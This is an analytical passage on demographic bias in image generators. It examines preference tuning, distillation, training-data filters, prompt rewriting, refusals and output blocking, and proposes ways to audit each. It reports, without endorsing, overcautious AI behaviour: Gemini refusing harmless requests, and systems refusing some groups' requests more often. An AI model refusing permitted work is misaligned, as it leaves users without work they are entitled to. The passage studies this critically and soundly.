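The starting model was the same each time, so these results are stronger evidence of cause than the LAION studies. Two versions of HPS had opposite effects, so knowing that a maker used preference tuning isn't enough to predict whether its model will show more men or more women. The size of the effect may differ for still images.

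Cai and colleagues trace these differences to the original human choices. In the data behind HPSv2.0, people favoured pictures of men for 18 of 26 activities, and in the data behind PickScore they favoured women for 11 of 18. Those counts are weak evidence on their own, because if people had no gender preference, splits at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time in the first case and 48% in the second. The preference models' scores are more informative. When Cai and colleagues tested the models on matched prompts, HPSv2.0 clearly favoured men, while HPSv2.1 and PickScore slightly favoured women.

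Preference scores can also reward sexualised depictions. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, adjusted the starting noise of three fast image models to raise the preference scores of their images. With PickScore, the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Such classifiers often make more errors on women, but the researchers also measured bare skin as a share of the visible person. This share rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men, so classifier error is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

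The same study found a strong shift towards white faces. The researchers searched for starting noise that made a prompt such as "A photo of a doctor" produce a person of a particular race and gender. 89.2% of the non-white people looked white after the researchers raised the HPS score, and 76.1% did after they raised the ImageReward score.

Lowering the scores instead of raising them more often left people's apparent race unchanged. This suggests that the scores themselves matter, rather than any adjustment pushing such unusual starting points back towards the model's white default. Since the models' weights never changed, these results show what the preference models reward, and a tuned model might respond less strongly.

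Results from released models don't follow a simple pattern. Qwen-Image and Playground v2.5 both had preference tuning, yet women made up only 13% of Qwen-Image's faces for "a person" and about 30% of Playground's for English job titles. Perhaps the tuning lowered the share of women, or perhaps the share would have been even lower without it. Testing each model just before and after its preference tuning would show which, but probably only the makers have both versions.

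### Distillation into faster versions

Distillation trains a student model to produce in a few steps what a teacher model produces in many. The student has different weights and may have different defaults, though users often treat it as a faster version of the same model.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *FAIntbench*, compared Stable Diffusion XL with three faster versions: Lightning, Turbo and LCM. They generated 800 images for each of 2,654 prompts and labelled them with CLIP. One score covers prompts that leave gender, race and age open, and compares the groups shown with population or workforce figures:

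score = (cosine similarity between the two sets of shares + 1) / 2

The other is the proportion of images that correctly show a group named in the prompt. Higher values mean less bias on both.

| Model | Groups left open | Groups named | Guidance scale | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.876 | 0.762 | 7 | 15 |
| XL Lightning | 0.863 | 0.717 | 1 | 4 |
| XL Turbo | 0.867 | 0.729 | 1 | 4 |
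| XL LCM | 0.867 | 0.703 | 1 | 4 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that distillation increases bias, perhaps because the student model learns from pictures that already contain the teacher's biases. All three students scored lower than XL on both measures, but the differences on the first measure are small. For gender alone, XL scored 0.941 and LCM, the lowest-scoring student, 0.935. If the reference were an even split, those scores would correspond to about 77% and 78% of images showing the majority gender. The scale also makes large biases look mild, since a model that showed only men would still score 0.85 against that reference.

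The race results support their conclusion somewhat more. The score fell from 0.806 for the original XL to 0.777 for Lightning, but only to 0.800 for Turbo. The larger drops on the second measure may partly reflect weaker prompt following in general, because a fast model that fails to depict "elderly" may also fail to depict "red" or "left-handed".

The models also ran with different guidance values and step counts, and Turbo's images were half the width and height of XL's, so distillation may not explain the whole difference. Running XL at several guidance values would show whether the distilled models' results fall within the range that guidance alone can produce.

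Luo and colleagues' ranking of the other models is less certain than it looks. They describe PixArt-Σ as the worst of the seven on the first score, but in their table Playground v2.5 scores slightly lower, at 0.8488 against 0.8495, which is effectively a tie.

### Community fine-tuning

Users can change a released model's style or subject matter by training it further on a small collection of images, and this may also change who appears in its output. Popular community checkpoints seem to sexualise women more than the original models do. In tests by Wei and colleagues, Proteus V0.3, a community model built on Stable Diffusion XL, showed women in only 3.0% of its faces for "a person". They didn't test Stable Diffusion XL itself, so it is unclear from their results whether the further training caused that skew.

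The broadest study of these models is by Vice and colleagues, who divided their 103 models into general-purpose, photorealistic, art and animation models. By their measures, the art and style-transfer models showed considerable bias. The general-purpose models improved over time, but because of how the measures work, that improvement isn't evidence about who appears in the images.

Each model produced three images for each of 100 objects. Software then captioned the images and compared the objects in the caption with those in the prompt:

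mismatch = 1 − (objects in both / objects in either)

If the prompt asks for an apple and the picture shows an apple on a tree, the prompt and picture share one object out of two, so the mismatch is 0.5. A picture of a man or a woman holding an apple would get the same score. Another measure in the study tracks which unrequested things recur. A model that constantly added men might score badly on that measure, but the score would combine men with trees, tables and any other unrequested additions.

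The third measure is how often an image classifier fails to recognise the requested object. This may count against art and animation models simply because a stylised apple is harder to recognise than a photographed one. A model could improve on all three measures and still show only men as surgeons. To find out whether defaults for people have become more balanced, someone could give the same 103 models the prompt "a person" and generate 100 images with each, or 10,300 in total.

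## Safety measures that change who appears

Steps meant to block harmful pictures can also change who appears in harmless ones. A request for "a firefighter" may produce more men because the company removed pictures of women from its training data, or more women because it rewrote the prompt.

| Safety measure | When it acts | What an auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training images | Before training | An ordinary picture |
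| Prompt rewriting | After the user submits the prompt | An ordinary picture, sometimes with the rewritten text |
| Refusal | Before generation | No picture |
| Blocking finished images | After generation | No picture, a black one or a replacement |

Filtering shapes the weights, so it also affects models that people download. The other three mostly belong to hosted systems.

### Filtering training images

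In its 2022 account of the filters behind DALL-E 2, OpenAI describes training two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image model, with the same settings, one on the full dataset and one on a dataset without the images that classifiers flagged as sexual or violent. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more images of men than women, and the filtered version produced almost only men. Since the two versions differed only in their data, this is good evidence that the filter caused the change, although OpenAI gives no counts.

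OpenAI suggests two reasons. Pictures of women in the dataset may be sexualised more often, and the classifiers may wrongly flag women more often. The company had set the classifiers to catch nearly all harmful images, even if that meant discarding many harmless ones. The classifiers removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

The filters reduced the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to about 48% of their combined uses. That change seems too small to explain why nearly all the CEOs in the generated images were men. The filters may have removed a larger share of the images of women in business settings, or the model may have exaggerated a small change in its data.

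OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving more weight to the kinds of images that the filters had thinned out. It trained a small classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and calculated

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

An image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so it counts as four copies in training. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within 1% of their original values, and the model's pictures came much closer to those of the unfiltered version. The method restores the balance of the original data, so most pictures of CEOs would still show men.

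For the next model, OpenAI loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones for graphic sexual and hateful images. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) says this reduced the bias against generating women, but gives no figures.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* says that the company removed adult content from the training data using a classifier made by LAION, which had compiled the data. A few weeks later, its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledged that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". According to Microsoft's model card, *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, version 2 used a strict cut-off of 0.1 for the score that marks an image as unsafe. Most of the extra training for 2.1 used 0.98, which removes only images the classifier is almost certain are unsafe.

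Stability AI doesn't say whether the strict filter removed more women than men, but it probably did. In Leu and colleagues' test on web photographs, what seems to be the same classifier wrongly flagged 18.5% of women and 0.7% of men. At those rates, a dataset with equal numbers of women and men would end up with 45% women.

### Prompt rewriting

In July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique for DALL-E 2 that applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender. In its internal tests, users became 12 times as likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI didn't give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

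With DALL-E 3, ChatGPT rewrites the user's prompt before the image model receives it. The system card reports that people in early testers' images were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions to describe people more diversely. On an internal test of how well the rewriting worked, the tuning raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. A second rewriting step would have raised it to 77.1, but OpenAI launched without one, partly because it would have slowed the system.

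In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah prompted DALL-E 3 and three other models with the names of 30 professions, generated 50 images for nearly every pairing of model and profession, and labelled gender by hand. DALL-E 3 showed more women than men in 28 of the 30 professions. The table gives the share of men for four of these professions.

| Profession | Stable Cascade | Stable Diffusion XL | Meta's Emu | DALL-E 3 |
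|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 100% | 98% | 82% | 18% |
| CEO | 100% | 100% | 98% | 22% |
| Doctor | 100% | 100% | 88% | 18% |
| Scientist | 100% | 96% | 68% | 24% |

A few of the published figures can't be exact. For example, 73% women among 50 pilots would be 36.5 women. But the contrast is far too large for that to matter.

OpenAI's API returned the rewritten prompts along with the pictures. In one case, "A Doctor" became a description of a South Asian woman in a white coat. When the researchers asked the system not to modify the prompt, it still produced a rewrite, this time describing a Middle Eastern man in his forties.

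Hammad and Sowah plausibly attribute the surplus of women to this rewriting, but they quote only two rewritten prompts and don't report how many specified a woman. According to the system card, DALL-E 3 already tended to show women before OpenAI tuned the rewriting, so the model itself may have contributed.

Other evidence suggests that the rewriting often determined who appeared in the image. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) found that DALL-E 3's rewritten prompts frequently specified gender, race and age, with words such as "African", "Caucasian" and "Hispanic".

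Hosted systems may also use information about the user. Hammad and Sowah used WhatsApp to ask Emu for images of a politician. With a Pakistani phone number, 86% of the images contained a Pakistani flag, and with a Ghanaian number the images contained a Ghanaian flag. An audit of such a system should therefore record the account's country.

Some open-weight models, including Qwen-Image and SANA 1.5, have a related step. They use a language model as the text encoder and give it a system prompt, a built-in instruction on how to interpret the user's words. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) found that removing this instruction made the encoded versions of neutral job prompts less strongly associated with gender. When they turned the encoded prompts back into words, gendered terms also appeared much less often. Auditors who run these models locally should report whether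 they kept the default instruction.

### The Gemini episode

In early February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini app, using the Imagen 2 model. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users soon complained about pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and about the app's apparent refusal to show white people. About three weeks after the launch, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

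According to Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), the company had tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people for prompts such as "someone walking a dog", but hadn't allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

Raghavan's post refers only to "tuning", which could mean changes to the weights, the prompts or both, although people often cite this as a case of prompt rewriting. The post confirms that the failures happened but gives no counts, so it doesn't show how common they were. Both problems could have reduced the share of white people in Gemini's images, and counting only the returned images would not have separated their effects.

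### The case for and against rewriting prompts for diversity

The main argument for rewriting prompts is that the system has to show somebody when a user asks for "a firefighter", and without a rewrite the picture will reflect whatever skew the model's training produced. Changing an instruction also takes much less computing than retraining, and it needn't make the pictures less accurate. Park and colleagues used the language models inside Qwen-Image and SANA to identify likely stereotypes in each prompt and write a new instruction that kept any traits the user had stated and encouraged variety in the rest. This reduced demographic skew in both models, while a score for following prompts barely changed (from 0.877 to 0.874 for Qwen-Image and from 0.785 to 0.784 for SANA).

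The main objection to rewriting prompts is that it overrides what people asked for, usually without notice. OpenAI's system card acknowledges that rewriting can alter a prompt's meaning, and says that early versions sometimes added people to scenes. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that an instruction extracted from ChatGPT in December 2023 assigned ancestries with "EQUAL probability" and was gone a month later. Such a rule may suit prompts for a generic firefighter, but it gives the wrong result for a Viking or a village in Japan.

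The same newsletter describes a study in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce target images. Automatic prompt rewriting cut DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 by 58%. This suggests that rewriting reduces users' control in general, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adding diversity.

Rewriting prompts can also introduce stereotypes. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) collected GPT-Image-1.5's rewrites of prompts such as "a living room" with a country added. They gave the original and rewritten versions to FLUX.2-dev and a fast variant of Stable Diffusion XL, neither of which rewrites prompts. Only the rewritten prompts made kangaroos a distinctive feature of the Australian images and pubs a distinctive feature of the British ones.

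Because each pair of prompts went to the same image model, this is strong evidence that the rewriting caused the difference. India was a partial exception, because the image models added markers such as the bindi even without rewriting. The main experiment covered only four English-speaking settings and looked at cultural clichés rather than people's gender or race.

Naming a group in the prompt doesn't always make the model show it. Dai and colleagues found that Qwen-Image, where its default was strongest, followed 97% of requests that matched the stereotype but only 54% of those that contradicted it. They also tested prompt rewriting and a method that adjusts the encoded prompt. The largest gain in a combined score for bias and accuracy was 9.5 points when the method was given the stereotype to counter, and 2.9 points when it had to look one up.

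Most of these objections concern how companies rewrite prompts, and some have fairly simple remedies. A system could leave stated traits and historical settings alone, choose the remaining traits at random from a published distribution, and let users see the final prompt or turn rewriting off. People would still disagree about which distribution to use, for the same reasons they disagree about reference populations.

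### Refusals

A refusal changes the mix of people when a system refuses requests for one group more often than requests for another. Suppose that half of 100 intended images show women, and the system refuses 40% of the requests for women but 10% of the requests for men. It returns 30 images of women and 45 of men, so women make up 40% of the images instead of 50%. In general,

women's share of returned images = p(1 − w) / [p(1 − w) + (1 − p)(1 − m)]

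where p is the intended share of women, and w and m are the refusal rates for women and men. If both rates were 40%, the system would return fewer images but women would still make up half of them.

A safety check can refuse images of women and men at different rates only if it has information about the person's gender. A check on the words "a surgeon" has no such information. But if the system first rewrites the prompt as "a female surgeon" and then checks it, the refusal rate could depend on gender even though the user never mentioned it.

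In March 2025, NDTV reported that a user found ChatGPT would draw "sexy men" but refused to draw "sexy women". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a bug and said the company would fix it. The report is based on one user's post, so it shows that the unequal treatment occurred but not how often.

*Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) tested refusals more systematically by asking GPT and Gemini to edit images of people. Requests with the word "gay" led to more refusals than those with "straight", and requests involving Asian or Hispanic identities led to more than those involving Black or white ones. Gemini refused much less often than GPT and responded more consistently to repeated requests. Refusal rates may differ when the user supplies only text.

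Refusals can also depend on the country in the prompt. Urman and colleagues found that DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5 disproportionately blocked political prompts about non-Western or authoritarian countries, while Imagen 4 returned an image for every prompt. They recorded a prompt as blocked only after up to five retries. If a system refused 40% of attempts at random, five refusals in a row would happen about 1% of the time, so retrying could hide most refusals. Auditors should also report how many first attempts failed.

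Some systems refuse so many requests that the remaining images may not be typical. In *CuRe* (2025), a test of how models depict different cultures, DALL-E 3 returned 33.5% of the images requested in the "People" category and 94.75% of those in "Architecture". Stable Diffusion 1.5 returned 98.8% of the images of people. In Dai and colleagues' benchmark, most of the requests for which Nano Banana 2 returned nothing concerned race, religion or profession, the topics a bias audit is most likely to cover.

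### Blocking finished images

A filter on finished images can block women and men at different rates even when neither the prompt nor the model favors one gender. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (2023) tested a filter set to block the most sexually explicit 5% of a model's output. It would have blocked 4.8% of the images of feminine-looking people and 3.1% of the images of masculine-looking people. If women and men had appeared equally often, those rates would have lowered the share of women only from 50% to 49.6%.

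Filters may block too few images on ordinary prompts to have much effect on who appears. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Stable Diffusion's Safety Checker flagged only 36 of 4,614 images. The effect can be larger for prompts that often produce bare skin. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* found that two of three classifiers wrongly flagged artworks of women significantly more often than artworks of men.

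Similar errors could affect DALL-E 3. OpenAI built a classifier for sexual content and used a Microsoft image-rating service to clean the training labels. If that service scored women as more "racy" than men, as a Microsoft tool did in The Guardian's tests, OpenAI's classifier may have learned the same bias. OpenAI checked 1,024 images by hand to choose a cut-off, but it reports no error rates by gender.

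Filters can also make a hosted model behave differently from a related model that people download. *OVERT* (2025) reports that the hosted FLUX1.1-Pro checks finished images for sexual and other unsafe content, and tends to reject some harmless prompts in those categories. The images it returns may therefore be less sexualised than those from the FLUX models that people run at home.

How an auditor counts blank results can change the findings. Suppose that 100 requests for "a person" return 40 pictures of women, 50 of men and 10 black images where a safety filter blocked the picture. Women make up 40% of all the files but 44% of the usable pictures. If all ten blocked pictures showed women, women made up 50% of what the model drew before filtering. More blanks make it harder to infer what the model drew. Labelling software that assigns a gender to every file could add another error, because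 it would label the black images too.

Blanks have an even larger effect on measures of sexualisation, since the filter is designed to remove sexualised images. If a model produces 100 images of women, 20 of them sexualised, and the filter blocks 15 of those 20, then 5 of the remaining 85 are sexualised, or about 6%. That figure correctly describes what users see, but the model's own rate is 20%.

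Some systems return a replacement instead of a blank, which is harder to detect. When DALL-E 3's classifier finds a sexual image, the system can run the prompt again and steer the picture away from what triggered the classifier. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes how "thinking mode" turns harmful requests into safe ones. On prompts designed to break the rules, 6.7% of the images generated in this mode broke them before filtering, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode. In both cases, an auditor could receive a full set of ordinary pictures without knowing that a safety measure had changed some of them.

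### What developers report about their own systems

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which compares GPT-4o's image generation with DALL-E 3. OpenAI used prompts that did not specify the person's traits, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", and repeated each one 20 times. The table gives the results for prompts about one person.

| Measure | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
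|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Black people | 0% | 19% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts that produced more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that produced more than one racial group | 52% | 85% |

GPT-4o did better on every measure, but it improved much more on race than on gender. For 54% of the prompts, all 20 images still showed the same gender. The 21% of images that showed women must therefore have come largely from particular prompts, rather than from a mix of women and men for each prompt.

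OpenAI also tested for the kind of error Gemini had made, using prompts such as "The founding fathers". GPT-4o generated people with the expected traits 97% of the time, and DALL-E 3 did so 92% of the time.

Other results for DALL-E 3 only partly agree with these figures. Hammad and Sowah found mostly women, Klassert and colleagues found nearly equal numbers of women and men, and OpenAI wrote in its 2023 system card that the model tended to show women by default. But Hammad and Sowah also cite an earlier study in which only 29.7% of DALL-E 3's images of medical professionals showed women, which is closer to OpenAI's figure. The 90% share of white people fits the default described in the system card, but it is about twice the share that Klassert and colleagues found. Changes to the rewriting instructions, the choice of prompts, or differences between ChatGPT and the API could explain some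 of this disagreement. OpenAI doesn't publish the full list of prompts or explain how it labelled the images, so outsiders can't check. The comparison between DALL-E 3 and GPT-4o is probably more reliable than either model's exact percentages, provided that OpenAI tested both in the same way.

The addendum also reports how often GPT-4o refused requests that OpenAI's rules allow. The rate was 14.4% for prompts based on testers' attempts to get around the safeguards and 0.7% for prompts that resembled everyday use. These figures aren't split by the gender or race of the person requested, so they can't show whether refusals changed the mix of people in the images.

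OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 contain less about bias than its earlier ones, with no figures on gender, race or skin tone. When OpenAI tested Images 2.5 on prompts designed to produce sexual images, the Sunburst model and its safeguards blocked 89.1% of the prompts, returned a safe image for 10.4% and returned an unsafe one for 0.52%. The card doesn't give separate results for women and men. Google's post about Gemini gave no demographic figures either. OpenAI already has the test it used in 2025, so running it on each new release and publishing the results should take little extra work.

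## Testing whether training data or a safety measure explains a difference

When Hammad and Sowah asked for pictures of a CEO, 78% of DALL-E 3's images showed women, compared with none of Stable Diffusion XL's. The two systems differ in training images, architecture, text encoder, tuning, prompt rewriting and output filters, and any of these could have contributed to the gap. Hammad and Sowah say they can't determine whether training data or architecture is responsible, because OpenAI has disclosed little about either. Generating more images would give a more precise estimate of the gap without identifying its cause.

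Every comparison between systems built by different companies has the same problem. Balestri presents his test of Gemini and GPT Image as a way to examine how design choices influence defaults, but the test shows only the combined effect of those choices. *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems* (2023) makes a more cautious comparison. Because Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL have such different architectures and training data, it reports only how much each model improved on its own baseline.

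### Why the two explanations overlap

A safety measure can work by changing the training data. OpenAI's filters for DALL-E 2 removed sexual and violent images before training, so any male skew the filters caused was also an effect of the training data.

Other steps are hard to classify as either safety measures or ordinary data cleaning. For example, OpenAI also removed near-duplicate images from the dataset to stop the model from reproducing training pictures, which could raise copyright or privacy problems. This removed almost a quarter of the images, about five times as many as the safety filters did. OpenAI reports how the removal affected copying and image quality, but not whether it changed who appeared in the pictures.

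Preference tuning is another possible source of bias, alongside raw data and external filters. Abdel Magid and colleagues point out that developers use the same kind of scoring network to select training images, tune a model and filter its finished pictures, so a bias in the scores could enter at any of these points. When the researchers adjusted the starting noise to raise the ImageReward score, without changing the image model's weights, more than 39% of the images labelled female changed to male.

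It is more useful to ask how the output would change if only one named step changed, because that question can have a clear answer even when the step is hard to classify.

### T2I-BiasBench and Gemini's better score

*T2I-BiasBench* (Jaiswal, Arjaria and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with three older open-weight models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, BK-SDM Base and Koala Lightning. One prompt asked for a fashion magazine cover with "the most beautiful person in the world". Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed white people in 74% of its covers, and its KL divergence from equal ethnic shares was 0.765, compared with 0.063 for Gemini. Jaiswal and colleagues attribute the difference to Gemini's safety training, particularly reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference tuning.

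The study didn't include a version of Gemini without that training, so several other explanations remain:

- Gemini may have learned from more varied pictures or from better captions.
- It is a newer and much larger system, and may interpret the prompt differently.
- The hosted system may have rewritten the prompt or blocked some images.
- The open models all ran at 512 × 512 pixels with fixed settings, while Gemini ran as a hosted system.
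- The labels may be less accurate for some models than for others.

Software assigned the labels by searching written captions for words about gender and ethnicity. The captioner was ChatGPT-5 according to the paper's methods section, but Gemini according to its limitations section. If it was Gemini, the model captioned its own images as well as its competitors'.

The Gemini score is also based on only 15 images, compared with about 100 for each open model. The published figures are consistent with five white, five Black, three Latino and two Asian people. Five out of 15 is compatible with a true white share of 12% to 62%. Even the top of that range is below Stable Diffusion's 74%, so Gemini probably shows fewer white people on this prompt.

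The twelvefold difference is much less certain. When the reference is equal shares, this version of KL divergence depends on the number of groups, k:

KL = ln(k) − entropy

Entropy measures how evenly the images are spread over the groups. The paper lists six ethnic groups, but its scores match a calculation with four groups for Gemini and five for Stable Diffusion, apparently because it counted only the groups that appeared. Using six groups for both would add ln(6/4), or 0.41, to Gemini's score and ln(6/5), or 0.18, to Stable Diffusion's. Gemini's score would then be about 0.47 and Stable Diffusion's about 0.95, a twofold difference. This assumes that none of Stable Diffusion's five groups was "unknown".

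The same problem affects the results for "A doctor performing surgery in a hospital". All 15 of Gemini's doctors were women, yet the paper gives Gemini a "bias amplification" score of 0.00 and concludes that it doesn't reinforce stereotypes. The formula adds up each group's distance from an equal share, so with two genders the score would be 1.00, the maximum.

Jaiswal and colleagues interpret the all-female result as overcorrection of a male stereotype. But Balestri found that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image showed women in 99% of its pictures of "a person", so the all-female doctors may reflect that default.

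The paper's composite bias score, which runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), doesn't support a general advantage for Gemini either. The average score over the three prompts about people is 0.41 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.53 for BK-SDM, 0.58 for Koala and 0.64 for Gemini. Gemini has the worst average even though it did best on the magazine cover.

### Switching one measure off

Running the same weights with a safety measure on and then off isolates that measure's effect. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* left open whether Stable Diffusion makes more sexual images of women or its Safety Checker flags images of women more readily. To test this, an auditor could turn off the blocking, have people rate all the images for sexual content, and compare their ratings with the checker's flags.

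Park and colleagues removed the built-in instructions that guide how Qwen-Image and SANA 1.5 interpret a prompt, to test their effect on bias. The average bias score, where 0 means equal shares, fell from 0.902 to 0.890 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 for SANA, though SANA's score for gender alone rose slightly.

These changes are small compared with the differences between models. The table shows results for plain job prompts, which the researchers labelled with a different vision-language model, InternVL3.

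| Model | Default instruction | No instruction | Instruction written to reduce bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0.848 | 0.844 | 0.781 |
| SANA 1.5 | 0.845 | 0.832 | 0.748 |

Four models that don't use a language model as their text encoder averaged 0.793 on the same prompts. Removing the instruction closed about 7% of the gap between Qwen-Image and that average, and about a quarter of the gap for SANA. Most of the gap must therefore come from something else, such as the encoder itself or the training images.

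A successful fix is weak evidence of what caused a difference. The last column shows that the new instructions brought both models below the average of the other four, even though the original instructions explained little of the gap.

The on-off test can also mislead because a model may have been trained with its instruction in place, so removing the instruction could create conditions absent from its training. The effect of one measure can also depend on which others are active.

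With a hosted system, usually only the company can run the full test. OpenAI did so for two parts of DALL-E 3's prompt rewriting, the tuned instructions and a second rewriting step with GPT-4. Together they raised the rewriting score by 14.5 points, close to the sum of their separate effects (3.2 and 10.8), so it is reasonable to credit each with its own share. The test didn't measure who appeared in the pictures.

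### Giving the rewritten prompts to an open model

Outsiders can test the effect of rewriting with a crossover if the hosted system returns its rewritten prompts. For "a CEO", the steps would be:

1. Request 200 images from the hosted system and save the rewritten prompt behind each one.
2. Generate 200 images with an open-weight model from the original prompt.
3. Generate one image with the open model from each of the 200 rewritten prompts.

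Using many different rewrites matters because 200 images from a single rewritten prompt that says "a woman" would show almost only women, even if the system rarely chooses that wording.

Suppose the shares of women are as follows. All the numbers are invented.

| Model | Original prompt | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Open model | 5% | 45% |
| Hosted model | Unknown | 50% |

The two systems differ by 45 percentage points when the user gives each the prompt "a CEO". Giving the open model the rewritten prompts raises its share by 40 points, closing 89% of the gap. With 200 images per cell, treated as independent, that rise has a margin of error of about 8 points. The remaining 5-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it could be due to chance.

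The result would show that the rewritten wording is enough to produce most of the gap in the open model. It wouldn't show how much the rewriting changed the hosted model's output, because nobody knows what that model would draw from the original prompt. Rewriting added 45 points if the model would have drawn 5% women without it, but added nothing to the overall share if the model would have drawn 50%. This uncertainty is realistic because DALL-E 3 already tended to draw women before OpenAI tuned the rewriting.

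An auditor could then test which part of the rewriting matters by replacing "a woman" or "a man" with "a person", changing the pronouns to match, and leaving the rest of each rewritten prompt unchanged. If the open model's share of women fell back to 5%, the words for gender would account for the effect. If it stayed near 45%, other details, such as clothing or setting, would matter more.

The open model also has to process the whole prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.5 would cut off many long rewrites, so a word near the end might change nothing. A small effect could then mean that the open model cut off the instruction, even if rewriting had a large influence on the hosted system.

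Urman and colleagues ran a crossover test for national clichés, but no full crossover seems to exist for gender or race. The closest evidence comes from Peinl, who had four language models rewrite job prompts to reduce bias and gave the rewritten prompts to open-weight image models. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, the share of women rose from 39% to between 44% and 49%, depending on the language model, and the share of non-white people rose from 25% to between 48% and 57%.

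Judging by the percentages, the original set included only about 59 people, so the change in the share of women could be due to chance, though the change in race is too large for that. Peinl's test shows that an open model can respond strongly to rewritten prompts, but he didn't use the rewrites that a hosted image system produces.

Reading the rewritten prompts without a crossover gives weaker evidence. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* found the word "traditional" in 23.2% of DALL-E 3's rewritten prompts for images labelled "impractical", compared with 4.7% for other images. The rewriting may have caused the difference, but the image model could have a similar tendency of its own.

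### Comparing sibling models and retraining

Sibling models share most of their development and differ in one later stage. *DefaultShift* (2026) compares accelerated models with slower reference models, using 32 occupation prompts and 64 seeds. The measured added gender bias was 0.070 for Turbo (interval 0.035 to 0.113) and 0.001 for both LCM and Lightning, whose intervals included zero.

All three models use distillation, but only Turbo showed a clear increase in gender bias, so the conclusion that distillation increases gender bias is too broad. Luo and colleagues found small differences that suggested an increase in LCM instead, perhaps because the two studies used different prompts and labels.

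Comparing sibling models isolates the effect of one stage only if the models are otherwise the same. A faster model may also have been trained on different pictures or need a different guidance scale. Any difference in bias can then be attributed only to the combined changes.

Cai and colleagues had more control because they tuned their video model themselves. They also built preference datasets with a chosen mix of people and report that changing this mix can steer the model's output. Because they changed the data deliberately, this result supports a causal link between the preference data and who appears in the videos.

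The most direct way to test a measure that acts before training, such as a data filter, is to train the model with and without it, as OpenAI did with two versions of GLIDE. When OpenAI reweighted the filtered data, the output moved back towards that of the unfiltered model, even though the removed images stayed out. This suggests that the altered mix of images mattered, not just the smaller size of the dataset.

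Two training runs can differ by chance, so training several models of each kind would give stronger evidence. The GLIDE result also may not apply to a different filter or a newer model. Most outside auditors can't afford to train the models this test requires.

### Checking the training data

When the training data are public, an auditor can check whether the output matches them. For example, women might appear in 10% of the training pictures whose captions resemble the prompt. If they also appear in 10% of the generated images, the data alone could explain the skew. If they appear in 50% of the generated images, something else probably raised their share.

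The reliability of the comparison depends on which training captions are chosen. Seshadri and colleagues found that most of a model's apparent exaggeration of bias in its training data disappeared when they used captions similar to the prompt. A match between the training data and the output also doesn't prove that the data caused the output, because the text encoder may have learned the same association elsewhere, or the effects of two later steps may have cancelled each other out.

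*T2I-BiasBench* claims to detect exaggeration without making this comparison. Its bias amplification formula compares a model's output with equal shares and doesn't use the training data, yet Jaiswal and colleagues say a score above 1.0 means the model exaggerates the bias in that data. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 1.08 on the magazine prompt. If 74% of the people on magazine covers in the training data were white, a model that copied this share exactly could get the same score.

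Researchers can properly check whether training data explains bias in Stable Diffusion 1.5, because they can search the public LAION data for captions similar to the prompts. They can't search Gemini's training data, so this method can't identify the cause of a difference between the two models.

### Bounds when refusals hide images

Refusals and blocked images can make a hosted system look different from an open model even if both would have drawn the same people. In *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, Meta's hosted generator refused some prompts, while the three open models refused none. The refusal rates of Meta's generator differed by race, although the differences weren't statistically significant. The comparison therefore used only the images left after refusals for Meta's generator, but complete sets for the other models.

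An auditor who knows the refusal rate can calculate how much the missing images could matter. If r is the share of requests that returned no image and s is the share of women among the returned images, the share of women before refusals lies between

s(1 − r) and s(1 − r) + r

The lower figure is the share of women if every missing image had shown a man, and the upper figure is the share if every one had shown a woman. For example, if 25 of 100 requests return nothing and 30 of the 75 returned images (40%) show women, the lower figure is 30 out of 100, or 30%, and the upper figure is 30 plus 25 out of 100, or 55%.

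If an open model shows 50% women on the same prompt, refusals alone could explain the 10-point gap. If it shows 20%, refusals alone can't explain the difference, because the lowest possible share for the hosted system is 30%. Both shares have sampling error, so a result just outside the bounds is not decisive.
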